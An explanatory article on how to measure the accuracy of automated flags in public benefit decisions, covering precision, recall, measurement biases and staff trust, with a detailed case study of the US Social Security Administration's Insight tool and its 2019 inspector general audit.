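# Accuracy and staff trust in automated flags used in public benefit decisions

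## What a flag is and how its accuracy is measured

Agencies that pay public benefits decide very large numbers of claims, and many use software to choose which ones a person should look at more closely. The software puts a mark, called a flag, on a claim or a draft decision. A caseworker, which here means any official who handles or decides claims, from a benefit-office clerk to a judge, then looks at the case and decides what to do. Agencies use flags to stop payments to people who do not qualify and to catch their own mistakes.

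There are three separate things to measure: how often the flags are right, how often staff believe they are right, and how often the final decision is right. The results can differ widely. A caseworker can overrule a wrong flag and decide correctly, or dismiss a correct flag and decide wrongly. Staff can also like a tool that misses most of the errors it should find.

### One claim, from application to appeal

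Suppose a warehouse worker with an injured back applies for a disability benefit at an agency that works like the US Social Security Administration but runs an extra fraud check on new claims. Errors can enter her claim before any software runs. She may leave out a part-time job, her doctor may send an old scan, or a clerk may type the wrong date. The software then compares her claim with tax records, finds earnings she did not report, and flags the claim. If she still has the part-time job, the flag is correct. If she left it two months ago and the tax record is out of date, the flag is a false positive, meaning a flag on a case that has no problem.

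A claim may be flagged because a tax record lists the claimant as still employed in a job she says she left. If she did leave, the flag is wrong. One call to the employer would settle the question, but a caseworker in a hurry may accept the tax record and wrongly refuse the claim. A caseworker can just as easily make a wrong decision when the flag is right, by believing the claimant's statement that she left when she still has the job.

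The worker appeals the refusal. *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, lists four levels of review that a claimant can usually go through: a reconsideration, a hearing before an administrative law judge, the agency's Appeals Council, and the federal courts. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, notes that support staff may write the first draft of the judge's decision, and that heavy caseloads can weaken the judge's check of it. Suppose this draft states on one page that the worker cannot lift more than ten pounds, and on another that she can go back to a job that involves lifting fifty. A second program flags the contradiction, and the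 writer can fix it before the judge signs.

Some errors will remain despite all this. SSA staff check random samples of cases before completion, as Ho and colleagues describe. The agency also reviews some favourable hearing decisions before it pays, but this covered only 1.6 percent of them in fiscal years 2014 and 2015, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General.

Appeals also give an incomplete picture of an agency's errors. Claimants who receive money they are not due have no reason to appeal, and those with a good case may have no lawyer. Ho and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals in which errors were about as common in the cases nobody appealed as in all cases. A low rate of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that an agency decides well.

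### Issue flags, risk flags and automatic decisions

The flag on the worker's earnings is a risk flag, which marks a claim that may be fraudulent, wrongly paid or no longer eligible. Checking a risk flag means finding out facts about the claimant's life that the agency may not hold. The flag on the contradictory draft is an issue flag, which marks a draft or finished decision that may contain an error. An issue flag concerns the agency's own paperwork, and a trained reader can often check it against the text and the rules. A false issue flag mostly wastes staff time, but a false risk flag can leave a claimant waiting for money, answering questions about her honesty, or losing a benefit she is due.

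SSA's Insight is an issue-flag tool. It extracts information from the text of a hearing decision and flags possible policy breaches and internal contradictions, with links to the relevant rules. Decision writers run it on drafts, and Appeals Council analysts run it on decisions judges have already issued.

Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes several kinds of risk flag that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses. One model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, and DWP staff review the requests that score above a threshold. Data-matching systems find discrepancies between the DWP's records and those of other departments. Another tool gives every recipient of housing benefit a risk score. When software produces a score, someone has to choose the threshold for flagging a case. A lower threshold catches more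 real problems but also flags more people who have done nothing wrong.

An official must agree with either kind of flag before it becomes a decision. In a fully automatic system, the software itself grants, refuses or stops a payment, so a false positive is immediately a wrong decision. The need for agreement protects claimants only to the extent that caseworkers really check the flags, since confirming every flag has the same result as letting the software decide.

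### Precision, recall and the base rate

A hypothetical agency has 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are wrong. Its tool flags 5,000 claims, and 1,000 of the flagged claims are wrong.

| | Wrong claims | Sound claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 94,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Suppose a tool checks 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 have a problem, and flags 5,000, of which 1,000 have a problem. The base rate is the share of all claims that have a problem, flagged or not, which is 2,000 of 100,000, or 2 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 1,000 of 5,000, or 20 percent. Recall is the share of all real problems that the tool flags, 1,000 of 2,000, or 50 percent. The false positive rate is the share of sound claims that the tool flags, 4,000 of 98,000, or about 4 percent.

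The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are false, which is 80 percent in this example. An agency could report a false positive rate of 4 percent for the same tool that a critic says is wrong in 80 percent of its flags, and both would be correct.

Whether 20 percent precision is poor depends on the alternative. If the agency picked 5,000 claims at random, it would expect to find 100 wrong ones. The tool finds 1,000, ten times as many. That may justify a quick second look at a file, but it would not justify stopping 5,000 people's payments. Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all claims that the tool sorts correctly, is little help here, because the tool scores 95 percent and one that never flagged anything would score 98.

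Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are wrong. With the same recall and false positive rate, the invented tool's precision would be about 58 percent if 10 percent of claims were wrong, and about 6 percent if only 0.5 percent were. If a developer tested it on 1,000 claims known to be wrong and 1,000 sound ones, its precision would be about 92 percent because half the claims in the test were wrong. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) make the same point about medical tests in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. When researchers recruit sick and healthy people separately, they set the mix themselves, so the study cannot directly measure how often a positive result is right.

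Medical researchers have studied these measures for longer than benefit agencies have, under other names. They call recall sensitivity and precision positive predictive value, and their specificity is one minus the false positive rate. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a 30-item checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, warn that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended the checklist with 18 new or modified items for tests that use AI. Accuracy figures for benefit flags may likewise not hold from one office to another, or from one year's claims to another's.

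### What counts as a correct flag

Calculating any of these numbers requires knowing which claims are really wrong. The judgement or record that settles this is called the reference standard. For a risk flag it might be the result of an investigation, and for an issue flag the opinion of an experienced reviewer. Bossuyt and colleagues define it as the best available method, which can still make errors, and in benefit work it plainly does. Ho and colleagues cite two judges who worked in the same SSA hearing office and had the same population of claimants. One granted 89 percent of claims and the other 19 percent, so a flag on a refusal could count as correct or false depending on which judge heard the case.

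An agency also has to decide what counts as an error. Some agencies ask whether an appeals court would send the decision back. This gives reviewers an external standard, but they can still pass a decision that reaches the right result for the wrong reasons, and the same faulty reasoning may lead to a later claim being wrongly denied. Ho and colleagues suggest checking reviewers' work against appeal results. If decisions that reviewers pass as free of error are sent back on appeal as often as decisions nobody reviewed, the agency may need to reconsider its standard.

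Even a good standard gives misleading results if the agency applies it only to flagged cases, a distortion called verification bias. If the invented agency checked all 5,000 flagged claims, it would correctly measure its precision as 20 percent. But it would know only about the 1,000 wrong claims that were flagged, so its recall would appear to be 100 percent when it is really 50 percent. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes the same problem with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend the confirming biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men below it.

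The cure is to check some unflagged claims too. A random 1,000 of the 95,000 would contain ten or eleven wrong ones on average, and scaling that up gives about 1,000 missed errors and the true recall. (With so few errors in the sample the estimate is rough, and how many claims an audit needs is a question for oversight bodies.)

Sometimes nobody can check whether a flag was right, because an earlier decision has removed the evidence. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the screening of calls to child-protection hotlines, an example in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), the outcome is visible only for the cases that staff choose to take up. Similarly, if an agency refuses a payment on suspicion of fraud and the claimant gives up, the agency may never learn whether the suspicion was correct. Statistical methods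 can estimate the missing outcomes if the cases with known outcomes resemble the others once recorded facts are taken into account. However, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the official may have acted on something the records do not contain. The paper's results for that situation give a range of possible values instead of a single figure.

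A reviewer who knows that software flagged a file may also search it harder, which medical researchers call diagnostic review bias. Suppose that reviewers of the 5,000 flagged claims count an additional 500 as faulty because of minor faults that they would overlook in other files. Measured precision would rise from 20 to 30 percent even though the tool had not improved.

DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025) describes a precaution against this. DWP mixes high-risk referrals with referrals from a control group, and the employee who handles a case receives no risk rating and does not know that a model made the referral. Issue flags are harder to hide because they are meant to show the reader where to look. Testing them fairly requires separate reviewers who read the decisions without the flags.

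The measurement becomes fully circular when the agency treats the caseworker's own decision as the truth. If a caseworker sees a flag and refuses the claim, the agency counts the flag as correct. If caseworkers agreed with every flag, measured precision would be 100 percent however bad the tool was. Researchers who study medical tests call this incorporation bias. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a study of scans for faulty brain shunts (tubes that drain fluid from the brain). The study used the surgeon's decision to operate as the reference standard, but the surgeon had already seen the scans.

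Hiding the flag from reviewers prevents it from influencing them, but they can still make mistakes. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that in 2024/25 the model was around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group. Both results were measured against officials' decisions, so officials' mistakes would affect the comparison even if they did not know which cases the model chose. Such mistakes can make a tool look worse than it is. If reviewers at the invented agency caught every real error but also wrongly found fault with 2 percent of sound claims, the tool's advantage over random selection would appear to fall from ten times to about five and a half. Mistakes can also make a tool look better than it is. A model that has learned from officials' past decisions may wrongly suspect some of the same claimants they do, and those errors would be counted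 as correct.

### What a staff survey can measure

Surveying the people who use a tool costs less than any of these methods. The SSA Office of the Inspector General asked Insight's users whether they found the flags accurate, whether they found them useful or valuable for their analysis, and how often they used the program. The answers measure perceived accuracy, usefulness and reported use. They are useful because staff who see no value in a tool will ignore it if they can, and a complaint about a particular flag may lead developers to a faulty rule.

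Perceived accuracy differs from precision because each respondent applies a personal standard, remembers the striking cases, and may never learn how a claim ended. It also doesn't reflect the tool's value very well. Caseworkers at the invented agency would see four false flags for every true one and might reasonably call the tool inaccurate, although it finds errors ten times as often as random selection would.

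A survey of staff cannot measure recall, because staff rarely see the errors that everyone missed. The invented tool missed 1,000 errors among 95,000 unflagged claims, about one in 95, and each of those claims looked sound unless the caseworker spotted the problem unaided. Staff do occasionally find such errors. An Insight user told the auditors about legal errors in a decision where the program had found none. The user's account shows that the program misses some errors, but not what share of them it misses.

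### Trust and reliance

How staff use a tool may also differ from what they say about it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. People can rely on a tool they distrust, or trust a tool without relying on it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students called AI answers unreliable, particularly in mathematics, but used them anyway because nothing else was available at two in the morning. A caseworker with a full queue and a mandatory tool may be in a similar position.

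A high rate of agreement with flags does not show that caseworkers rely on them sensibly. A caseworker may have reached the same view independently, or may have accepted the flag without reading the file. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments had participants decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, so measuring either one requires knowing which advice was correct. Ratings of trust and confidence do not provide that information. Most of these experiments also used lay participants, so their results may not apply to trained officials.

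Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Bias in the Loop*, an article on AI in fraud detection, Ugale (2026) distinguishes it from flaws in the model itself and argues that agencies should design with it in mind, because over-reliance on a risk score is a predictable result of working under pressure.

At the invented agency, a tool with 20 percent precision can reduce or increase the number of wrong claims, depending on how caseworkers respond to its flags. Without the tool, 2,000 claims are wrong. The tool flags 1,000 of these, along with 4,000 sound claims. Suppose caseworkers correct 800 of the flagged claims that are wrong and introduce errors into 400 of the sound ones. The agency ends with 1,600 wrong claims: 1,000 that the tool missed, 200 that caseworkers failed to correct, and 400 new ones. If caseworkers instead act on every flag,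 they correct all 1,000 of the wrong claims that were flagged but introduce errors into all 4,000 of the sound ones. The agency then ends with 5,000 wrong claims, two and a half times as many as without the tool.

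## How the US Social Security Administration tested its Insight flags

The Social Security Administration (SSA) tested Insight between 2017 and 2019. Agency staff measured the precision of two flags and compared cases that analysts handled using Insight with cases they handled without it. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reported the results in its April 2019 audit but gave no figure for recall.

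### Where Insight comes into a claim

After a hearing, the judge gives instructions to a decision writer, who runs Insight on the draft before the judge reviews and signs it. If the claimant appeals, an Appeals Council analyst runs Insight on the issued decision and recommends that the Council leave it alone, change it, reverse it, or remand it (send it back to a judge). A senior official (an appeals judge or appeals officer) then acts on the recommendation, or returns the case if the analyst's work is poor.

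The Council's staff office, the Office of Appellate Operations, built Insight. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) traces the program to 2015, when Kurt Glaze, an SSA attorney with an interest in computer science, proposed it to the office's managers. The office had already spent years recording why cases went wrong. *An Operational Approach to Eliminating Backlogs in the Social Security Disability Program* (Ray and Sklar, 2019) describes an electronic form, in use from March 2008, that guided analysts through a map of the roughly 2,000 kinds of decision possible in a disability claim. The office could count the reasons for remands from the answers, so Insight's developers knew which mistakes were common before they wrote any checks.

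Most of this history comes from insiders. Glaze is the program's product owner, and Gerald Ray, who co-wrote both accounts, helped run the appeals office.

### How a flag arises

The appeals office stored hearing decisions as scanned images, so its specialists first converted them to searchable text. Staff then read thousands of decisions to identify wording that was and was not associated with frequent causes of remand. Insight uses patterns learned from those examples, along with fixed rules, to check a decision for roughly 30 kinds of problems.

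SSA's procedures make disability decisions easier for software to read. Each decision follows five steps in a fixed order, and writers start from templates that include a standard prompt for each step. Insight can therefore locate the finding on a claimant's past work without interpreting the whole document. It allows for misspellings and different phrases with the same meaning, and it takes some facts from SSA's case system. For example, it can use the claimant's date of birth to check whether an age-related regulation the writer cites applies to her.

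The draft about the injured warehouse worker, an invented example based on techniques that Ray and Sklar describe, shows how a flag might work. It has a ten-pound lifting limit on one page and a fifty-pound job on another. The ten-pound limit is part of her residual functional capacity, the most she can still do at work despite her condition. The judge needs this finding to decide whether she can return to her old job or do another. SSA usually expresses lifting in ten-pound steps and standing in hours out of an eight-hour day, so software can extract the limit as a number. Insight searches the finding for a pattern such as "lift" near a number and "pounds", and records ten. In the section on past work, it finds fifty pounds and the conclusion that she can return to that job. It raises a flag because the two findings conflict.

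The writer sees a short report with links to the problem sentence and the relevant policy. The ten-pound limit may be a typing error, which takes a moment to fix. If the conclusion about the old job is wrong, the refusal is in doubt and the judge has to look again. The flag may also be a false positive if the limit comes from a doctor's opinion that the judge mentioned only to reject. Insight does not recommend a remedy. According to Glaze and colleagues, the interface displays a reminder that staff should treat its output as a starting point for their own analysis.

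Mental limitations are harder to check this way. Ray and Sklar point out that SSA grades them with words such as "moderate" and "marked", which are hard to translate into what a person can do at work. If a draft gives a claimant a moderate limit in concentration and then lists a production-line job as work she can do, experienced reviewers could disagree about whether it contradicts itself. Flags about lifting are therefore probably more precise than flags about concentration.

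Insight also does not help staff judge the medical evidence, so it can miss errors about the claimant in a decision that is consistent and follows every template. If the worker's records showed that she could lift thirty pounds, but the draft listed ten throughout, the program would find no contradiction.

### The pilot and the five-month study

The appeals office began a voluntary pilot in January 2017. Forty-six analysts, 83 percent of those with access, used Insight on a total of 660 decisions. Most of those who answered the office's survey called the flags accurate and useful, and more than 70 percent said they would use the program in future. The survey measured perceived accuracy among volunteers who had used Insight on an average of about 14 decisions each. Glaze and colleagues write that the pilot's results, including the survey, were critical to the office's decision to expand the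 release and supported the later funding for extending Insight to the hearing offices.

All analysts and senior officials in the appeals office could use Insight from August 2017. The office then examined about 50,000 cases from the first five months. Analysts used the program 55 to 60 percent of the time, and senior officials about 25 percent. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reports three differences:

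- Users recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case, and non-users 0.7.
- Users' average processing time was 4.7 days shorter per case.
- Senior officials returned 12.6 percent of users' cases for quality problems, and 21.5 percent of non-users' cases.

With so many cases, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the analysts chose whether to use Insight, and those who chose it may already have been better at the job. For example, Insight might have had no effect, while careful analysts had 5 percent of their cases returned and hasty ones had 30 percent. If careful analysts handled 70 percent of the cases worked with Insight and 34 percent of the rest, the return rates would be 12.5 and 21.5 percent, almost exactly what the office found. Nothing in the audit rules out an imbalance this large, though a smaller one would explain only part of the gap.

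Insight users and non-users may also have differed in the cases they handled. As late as November 2018, staff did not use Insight on dismissals or on partially favourable decisions, in which the claimant wins only part of what she asked for. The auditors do not report whether the study excluded such cases from the comparison. If it included them, the non-users' figures cover a different mix of cases from the users' figures.

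Comparing each analyst's return rate before and after August 2017 would have controlled for differences between analysts. Turning the program on for a random half of cases would also have controlled for differences between cases.

The return rate is still the best of the three measures, because someone other than the analyst made the judgement. But that judgement was not fully independent of Insight. When a senior official also ran the tool, an analyst who had dealt with every flag would seem thorough, because the official was looking at the same flags.

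The extra recorded errors are weaker evidence. Insight users recorded about 90 errors per 100 cases, and non-users about 70. The additional 20 could be real errors that analysts would otherwise have missed, false flags that analysts accepted because of automation bias, or small faults that would not have changed the outcome. The auditors describe no blind second review that could tell these apart.

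The time saving of 4.7 days is hard to interpret because the office first excluded time added by certain events, including actions that need the signatures of two appeals judges. SSA policy requires two signatures for every remand, so if Insight led analysts to recommend more remands, the calculation would have left out the extra days for the second signature. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to time the analysts' own work, but the result does not show how long claimants waited. The auditors also give no average to compare with the 4.7 days, so readers cannot tell whether the saving was large or small.

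### Precision for two flags, and the missing recall

In a second study, the office looked at two flags in detail and found that Insight's precision on them was greater than 86 percent, so fewer than one flag in seven was false. People who used Insight also did better on the problems these flags identify, but they had chosen to use it, so this is again a correlation.

For an issue flag, 86 percent is a good result, since a false one wastes little more than staff time. But Insight had roughly 30 checks, and the auditors don't name the two flags tested or explain how the office picked them. If these two produced a fifth of all flags, and the others were right 60 percent of the time, precision for the whole program would be about 65 percent. The 60 percent is hypothetical, and the real figure could be higher or lower. The auditors also don't explain who decided whether a flag was correct, or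 whether that person had seen the flag before deciding.

The appeals office measured this precision on its own work, which is largely appeals by claimants unhappy with a decision. Hearing offices first used Insight on drafts of fully favourable decisions, which grant everything the claimant asked for. If an error is rarer in those drafts, precision will be lower there.

Recall matters at least as much for a tool meant to catch mistakes. Ray and Sklar come closest to giving a figure when they write that Insight can correctly identify "more than one-third of the issues that generate Appeals Council remands". They do not explain how this was measured. The phrase could mean that Insight detects more than a third of the individual errors that lead to remands, or that it has checks for more than a third of the types of error, in which case it might still miss many errors of those types. Either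 way, Insight misses a large share of the problems, which is unsurprising because many disputes about disability depend on the medical evidence. A clean Insight report is therefore not proof that a decision is sound.

### Little measurement in the hearing offices

SSA hoped that Insight would be most useful before a decision was issued. The number of people waiting for a hearing had grown from 705,367 at the end of fiscal year 2010 to 1,122,014 at the end of fiscal year 2016, and every remand adds to the queue. In its 2017 plan for reducing the backlog, the agency expected Insight to improve drafts and reduce remands. Five hearing sites began using it in September 2017. A year later, SSA had extended it to decision writers nationwide, and it required them to use it on fully favourable decisions. By the time of the audit, the agency had spent more than $3.4 million on the program.

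Hearing managers tracked how often staff ran Insight and which flags it raised. Staff ran it 6,636 times between April and August 2018, but managers counted each run separately, even on the same draft, so the number of decisions checked is unknown. The managers also listed the five most common flags. A flag may be common because writers often make that mistake or because the rule behind it is faulty. The counts do not distinguish between these causes or show whether writers changed anything in response.

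The managers did not compare the quality of drafts written with and without Insight, and they had no reports on whether remands, the cases the Appeals Council sends back, had fallen. The SSA Office of the Inspector General therefore could not determine whether the program had improved decisions at this level. When the auditors shared their preliminary results in February 2019, SSA replied that Insight could not guarantee fewer remands because many factors affect them, but it had not changed its published plan to reflect this.

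SSA had a valid point about remands, which were already falling before anyone used Insight. Ray and Sklar report that in 2012 the Council let stand about three quarters of the judges' decisions it reviewed, excluding cases sent back for reasons outside the judge's control. The share was nearly 90 percent by 2015, so a further fall in remands after 2017 might have just continued the trend. To measure Insight's own effect, SSA would have had to compare similar offices with and without it during the staged release, before every office had it.

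The way SSA used Insight also did not suit the goal of reducing remands. SSA required writers to use it only on fully favourable decisions, few of which reach the Appeals Council, because the winners seldom appeal and the Council's own sample is small. Even removing every error from these decisions would hardly have changed the number of remands. The hearings office planned to extend the requirement to unfavourable decisions, where an effect on remands would be easier to see.

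### Lapsed tracking and unreviewed rules

The appeals office measured its own results but stopped after the first five months. It told the auditors that updating the reports by hand took too many resources, and it planned to start again during fiscal year 2019. SSA released a new version of Insight in December 2018, so the published figures came from an older version than the one staff were then using.

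The auditors were also concerned that the Office of Retirement and Disability Policy, which leads on policy for the whole agency, had not reviewed the policy links behind each flag. Experts in the appeals office had chosen the links, and other teams in the same office had checked them. If the appeals office read a rule differently from the policy office, a flag could score perfectly on precision and still be wrong about SSA policy. The appeals office had also designed the program, written the flags and run both studies, and its senior officials had decided which cases to return, so a review by the policy office would have added an outside judgement.

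The auditors recommended that SSA develop metrics to determine whether Insight was achieving its goals, decide whether to require appeals analysts to use it, and have the policy office review the flags. The agency agreed to all three recommendations but gave no dates in its reply. The auditors had also surveyed staff, and some Insight users reported inaccurate flags.

The order in which SSA acts on the first two recommendations matters because once every analyst has to use Insight, the agency will have no comparison group. While use is voluntary, it can still randomly assign cases to be worked with or without the program. In the hearing offices, SSA required use first and planned to evaluate the program later. For the December 2018 version, it planned to count how often writers changed a draft after a flag and to compare decisions written with and without Insight. The auditors said it would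 also need to track remands.

### Insight since 2019

Three years after the audit, Glaze and colleagues wrote that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and remand rates had been limited. They cited internal SSA studies linking Insight to better and faster work, and added that many of its flags still relied on fairly simple machine learning.

SSA has kept using Insight. The Social Security Administration (2024) listed it in an inventory of AI systems as support for staff at the hearing and appeal levels, but gave no accuracy figures. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025), a report by specialists in disability policy and technology, describes its use on draft hearing decisions and at the Appeals Council. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", and its current web page, *Super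 intelligence at Social Security*, links to a public list of its systems and names stronger oversight as an aim.

In August 2024, the chairman and the senior minority member of the Senate Finance Committee wrote to SSA about its AI systems, asking what metrics it used to judge Insight, when it would stop using the program, and how it had measured the program's effect on human decisions (Wyden and Crapo, 2024). Five years earlier, the auditors had recommended that SSA develop such metrics. Outside researchers would struggle to answer the senators' questions because the program's data are closed to the public for privacy or security reasons, according to its entry in the federal data catalogue (*INSIGHT*, last updated March 2025).

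Waiting times alone are not enough to judge Insight. In 2016, SSA promised to evaluate new technology for hearings partly by whether it reduced waiting times, which then averaged 543 days. The Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* gives a more recent average of 265 days. Insight may have contributed to the drop, but so may changes in staffing, the number of appeals and the agency's other software.

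Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Redesigns Fully Favorable Disability Hearing Decisions* (2026) reports a new design for some decisions of the kind on which SSA first required writers to use Insight. The agency's announcement did not specify which ones. Insight relies partly on the templates' standard wording to locate the parts of a decision, so a new layout could make some flags more accurate and others less. SSA would have to test the flags on the new documents to find out.

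## What Social Security staff said about Insight, and what was corrected

SSA measured precision for only two of Insight's roughly 30 checks, so the main evidence for the rest is staff opinion. In 2018 the SSA Office of the Inspector General sent a survey to 633 employees of the appeals office and the hearing offices who could use the program, including analysts, judges, decision writers and quality reviewers. Of the 302 who replied, 274 had used Insight on at least one case, and most of those users answered favourably.

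| Users who said that they | Appeals office (204) | Hearing offices (70) | All users (274) |
|---|---|---|---|
| understood the flags | 201 (99%) | 68 (97%) | 269 (98%) |
| found the flags accurate | 163 (80%) | 56 (80%) | 219 (80%) |
| found the flags useful or valuable | 155 (76%) | 48 (69%) | 203 (74%) |
| used Insight in all or most cases | 162 (79%) | 31 (44%) | 193 (70%) |
| worked faster with it | 75 (37%) | 7 (10%) | 82 (30%) |
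| worked slower with it | 15 (7%) | 16 (23%) | 31 (11%) |
| knew of a way to send feedback | 135 (66%) | 42 (60%) | 177 (65%) |
| had sent feedback on a problem | 65 (32%) | 32 (46%) | 97 (35%) |

The auditors had no stake in the program, unlike the appeals office, which built Insight and surveyed its own volunteers during the pilot. All the answers are about the version SSA replaced in December 2018.

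### Why few hearings staff worked faster

The two groups agreed about Insight's accuracy but disagreed about how it affected their speed. In the hearing offices, more users said Insight slowed them down than said it sped them up.

The most likely reason is when the flags arrive. An appeals analyst only has to describe a flagged problem in a recommendation, but a decision writer has to fix it in the draft. One user told the auditors that Insight gave most of its feedback after the case was complete, so acting on it meant rewriting part of the decision.

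In the invented case of the injured warehouse worker, the draft includes a ten-pound lifting limit but has her returning to a job that involves lifting fifty pounds. If the limit is right, the writer has to redo the section on her past work and add one on whether she could do any other job, a step SSA's rules require only when a claimant cannot return to her old job.

Appeals staff also had Insight tools that saved typing and looking things up, even when the flags were wrong. Insight could fill in an analysis template with the facts of the case. It also calculated the claimant's age at the start and end of the period in dispute, and the appeal deadline, allowing for weekends and federal holidays. Appeals staff had more practice too, since 79 percent of them used Insight in all or most of their cases. The auditors asked only about the program's overall effect on processing time, so the answers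 do not show how much each of these factors contributed.

A slower draft can still save the agency time. When the Appeals Council sends a case back, it usually cancels the whole decision and the judge has to issue a new one. If an extra half hour of rewriting prevents that, it saves time overall, but the time saved is someone else's, months later. Such savings would also have been rare at first, because the hearing offices started with fully favourable decisions, which claimants seldom appeal.

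### Complaints in the free comments

The auditors asked users for any other comments, then sorted the comments by subject. Seventy-one users wrote that flags were inaccurate or needed improvement, while 67 wrote that the program was useful and valuable. Forty-nine called the flags immaterial, and 34 said the program added nothing to their review. A comment could count under more than one subject, so these groups overlap.

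When the auditors asked whether the flags were useful, 71 users answered "no", but they were not all the same people as the 71 who commented on faulty flags. Appeals staff made 59 of the comments about faulty flags but gave only 49 of the "no" answers, so at least ten of them criticised the flags and still found them useful.

The comments also show the limits of a yes-or-no question about accuracy. Among appeals users, 41 answered that the flags were inaccurate, but 59 wrote that flags were inaccurate or needed improvement, so at least 18 people called the flags accurate and still complained about them. Some may have wanted clearer wording or additional checks, which are not complaints about accuracy. Others may have thought that most flags were right and a few were consistently wrong. Both groups could answer "yes", and the auditors offered no scale for rating how often a flag was right.

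A flag can be correct but immaterial. If a decision gives the wrong date for a medical appointment that has no bearing on the outcome, a flag on the date is almost useless, but a precision study would normally count it as a success. About 20 percent of appeals users complained about immaterial flags, compared with 11 percent of hearings users. The difference may come from their jobs, because an appeals analyst has to decide whether an error justifies reopening a decision, whereas a hearings writer can simply correct the date. Staff who see many trivial flags may start to skim them, which would not show up in a high precision figure.

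The auditors describe two complaints about particular decisions:

- One user, mentioned earlier, found legal errors that Insight had missed. The auditors' question about accuracy would not have captured this, because it covered only the errors that Insight described.
- Another user said that Insight flagged an error in a fully favourable decision's residual functional capacity, the finding on what the claimant can still do, even though the finding complied with feedback from the appeals office. If the user was right, this was a false positive, and an odd one, since experts in that same office had chosen the policies behind the flags.

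Neither example shows how common the problem was, and the auditors do not say whether anyone checked the two decisions or fixed the program afterwards. One user, however, said that Insight had caught problems he had missed, though it had not much changed how he analysed cases or how long they took him.

The auditors did not ask whether anyone had accepted a false flag or stopped looking for errors after a clean report. In reply to an open question, 15 users said they used Insight mainly to double-check their own analysis. This gives some protection against automation bias, because the caseworker forms a view before seeing the software's output. But the comments do not show how many other users worked the same way.

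### Eighty percent of staff and 86 percent of flags

The auditors' survey counted people, while SSA's own study, which put the precision of two flags above 86 percent, counted flags. The survey therefore does not confirm the study, even though the figures look alike.

The share of staff who are satisfied with a tool's accuracy can be higher than its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose eight analysts see ten flags each, nine of them correct, and two analysts with more difficult cases see 100 flags each, half of them correct. If the first eight call the flags accurate and the other two do not, 80 percent of staff are satisfied, but only 172 of the 280 flags, or 61 percent, are correct. Precision could also be far higher than the share of satisfied staff if some analysts call a tool inaccurate after two or three annoying mistakes.

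The survey and the study also covered different flags and assessed them in different ways. Users answered based on whatever flags they had seen, which could have come from any of the roughly 30 checks, and the auditors did not compare their answers with checked cases. A user might reasonably say "yes" to flags that are right 60 percent of the time, because such flags are still worth checking. The survey results are therefore compatible with precision well below 86 percent on the checks that SSA did not study.

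The 331 people who did not reply add more uncertainty. About 300 of them would have used Insight if they used it at the same rate as those who replied. If only 60 percent of those 300 would have called the flags accurate, the share for all users would fall from 80 to about 70 percent. It could equally be higher than 80, because people with a grievance may be more likely to reply. The hearings figure is even less certain because it comes from only 70 users. Allowing for chance alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 69 to 88 percent, so the exact match between the two offices means little.

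### How staff could report a bad flag

SSA collected feedback on Insight through an option in the program, a support mailbox, site visits, discussions with users, and a message board where staff could propose improvements and vote on them. Even so, 35 percent of users said there was no way to submit feedback. Hearings staff were a little less likely than appeals staff to know how to submit feedback, but more likely to have reported a problem.

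In November 2018 SSA told the auditors that feedback rates had been "fairly minimal". That is consistent with 35 percent of users having sent some, because a user could see hundreds of flags and send feedback only once. If each of the 274 users had seen 200 flags, and 97 of them had reported one each, SSA would have heard about fewer than one flag in 500. Even if only one flag in seven was false, about 99 percent of the false ones would have gone unreported. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that flags are accurate. Developers are even less likely to hear about errors that Insight fails to flag, because staff rarely notice them.

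Staff may also stop reporting problems if nothing seems to happen. This happened at SSA with a separate scheme that lets judges question the Appeals Council's reasons for sending cases back. According to the agency's account in the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Appeals Council Workloads*, the scheme received 22 referrals in fiscal year 2020, and judges felt they got no meaningful review or response. SSA then overhauled the scheme, which had received 110 referrals for fiscal year 2021 by that September. SSA does not explain which change made the difference, and questioning a colleague's order is not the same as reporting a software fault. Still, the judges evidently had more to report than the 22 referrals suggested. The same could be true of Insight's users, and the auditors do not say whether those who sent feedback ever received an answer.

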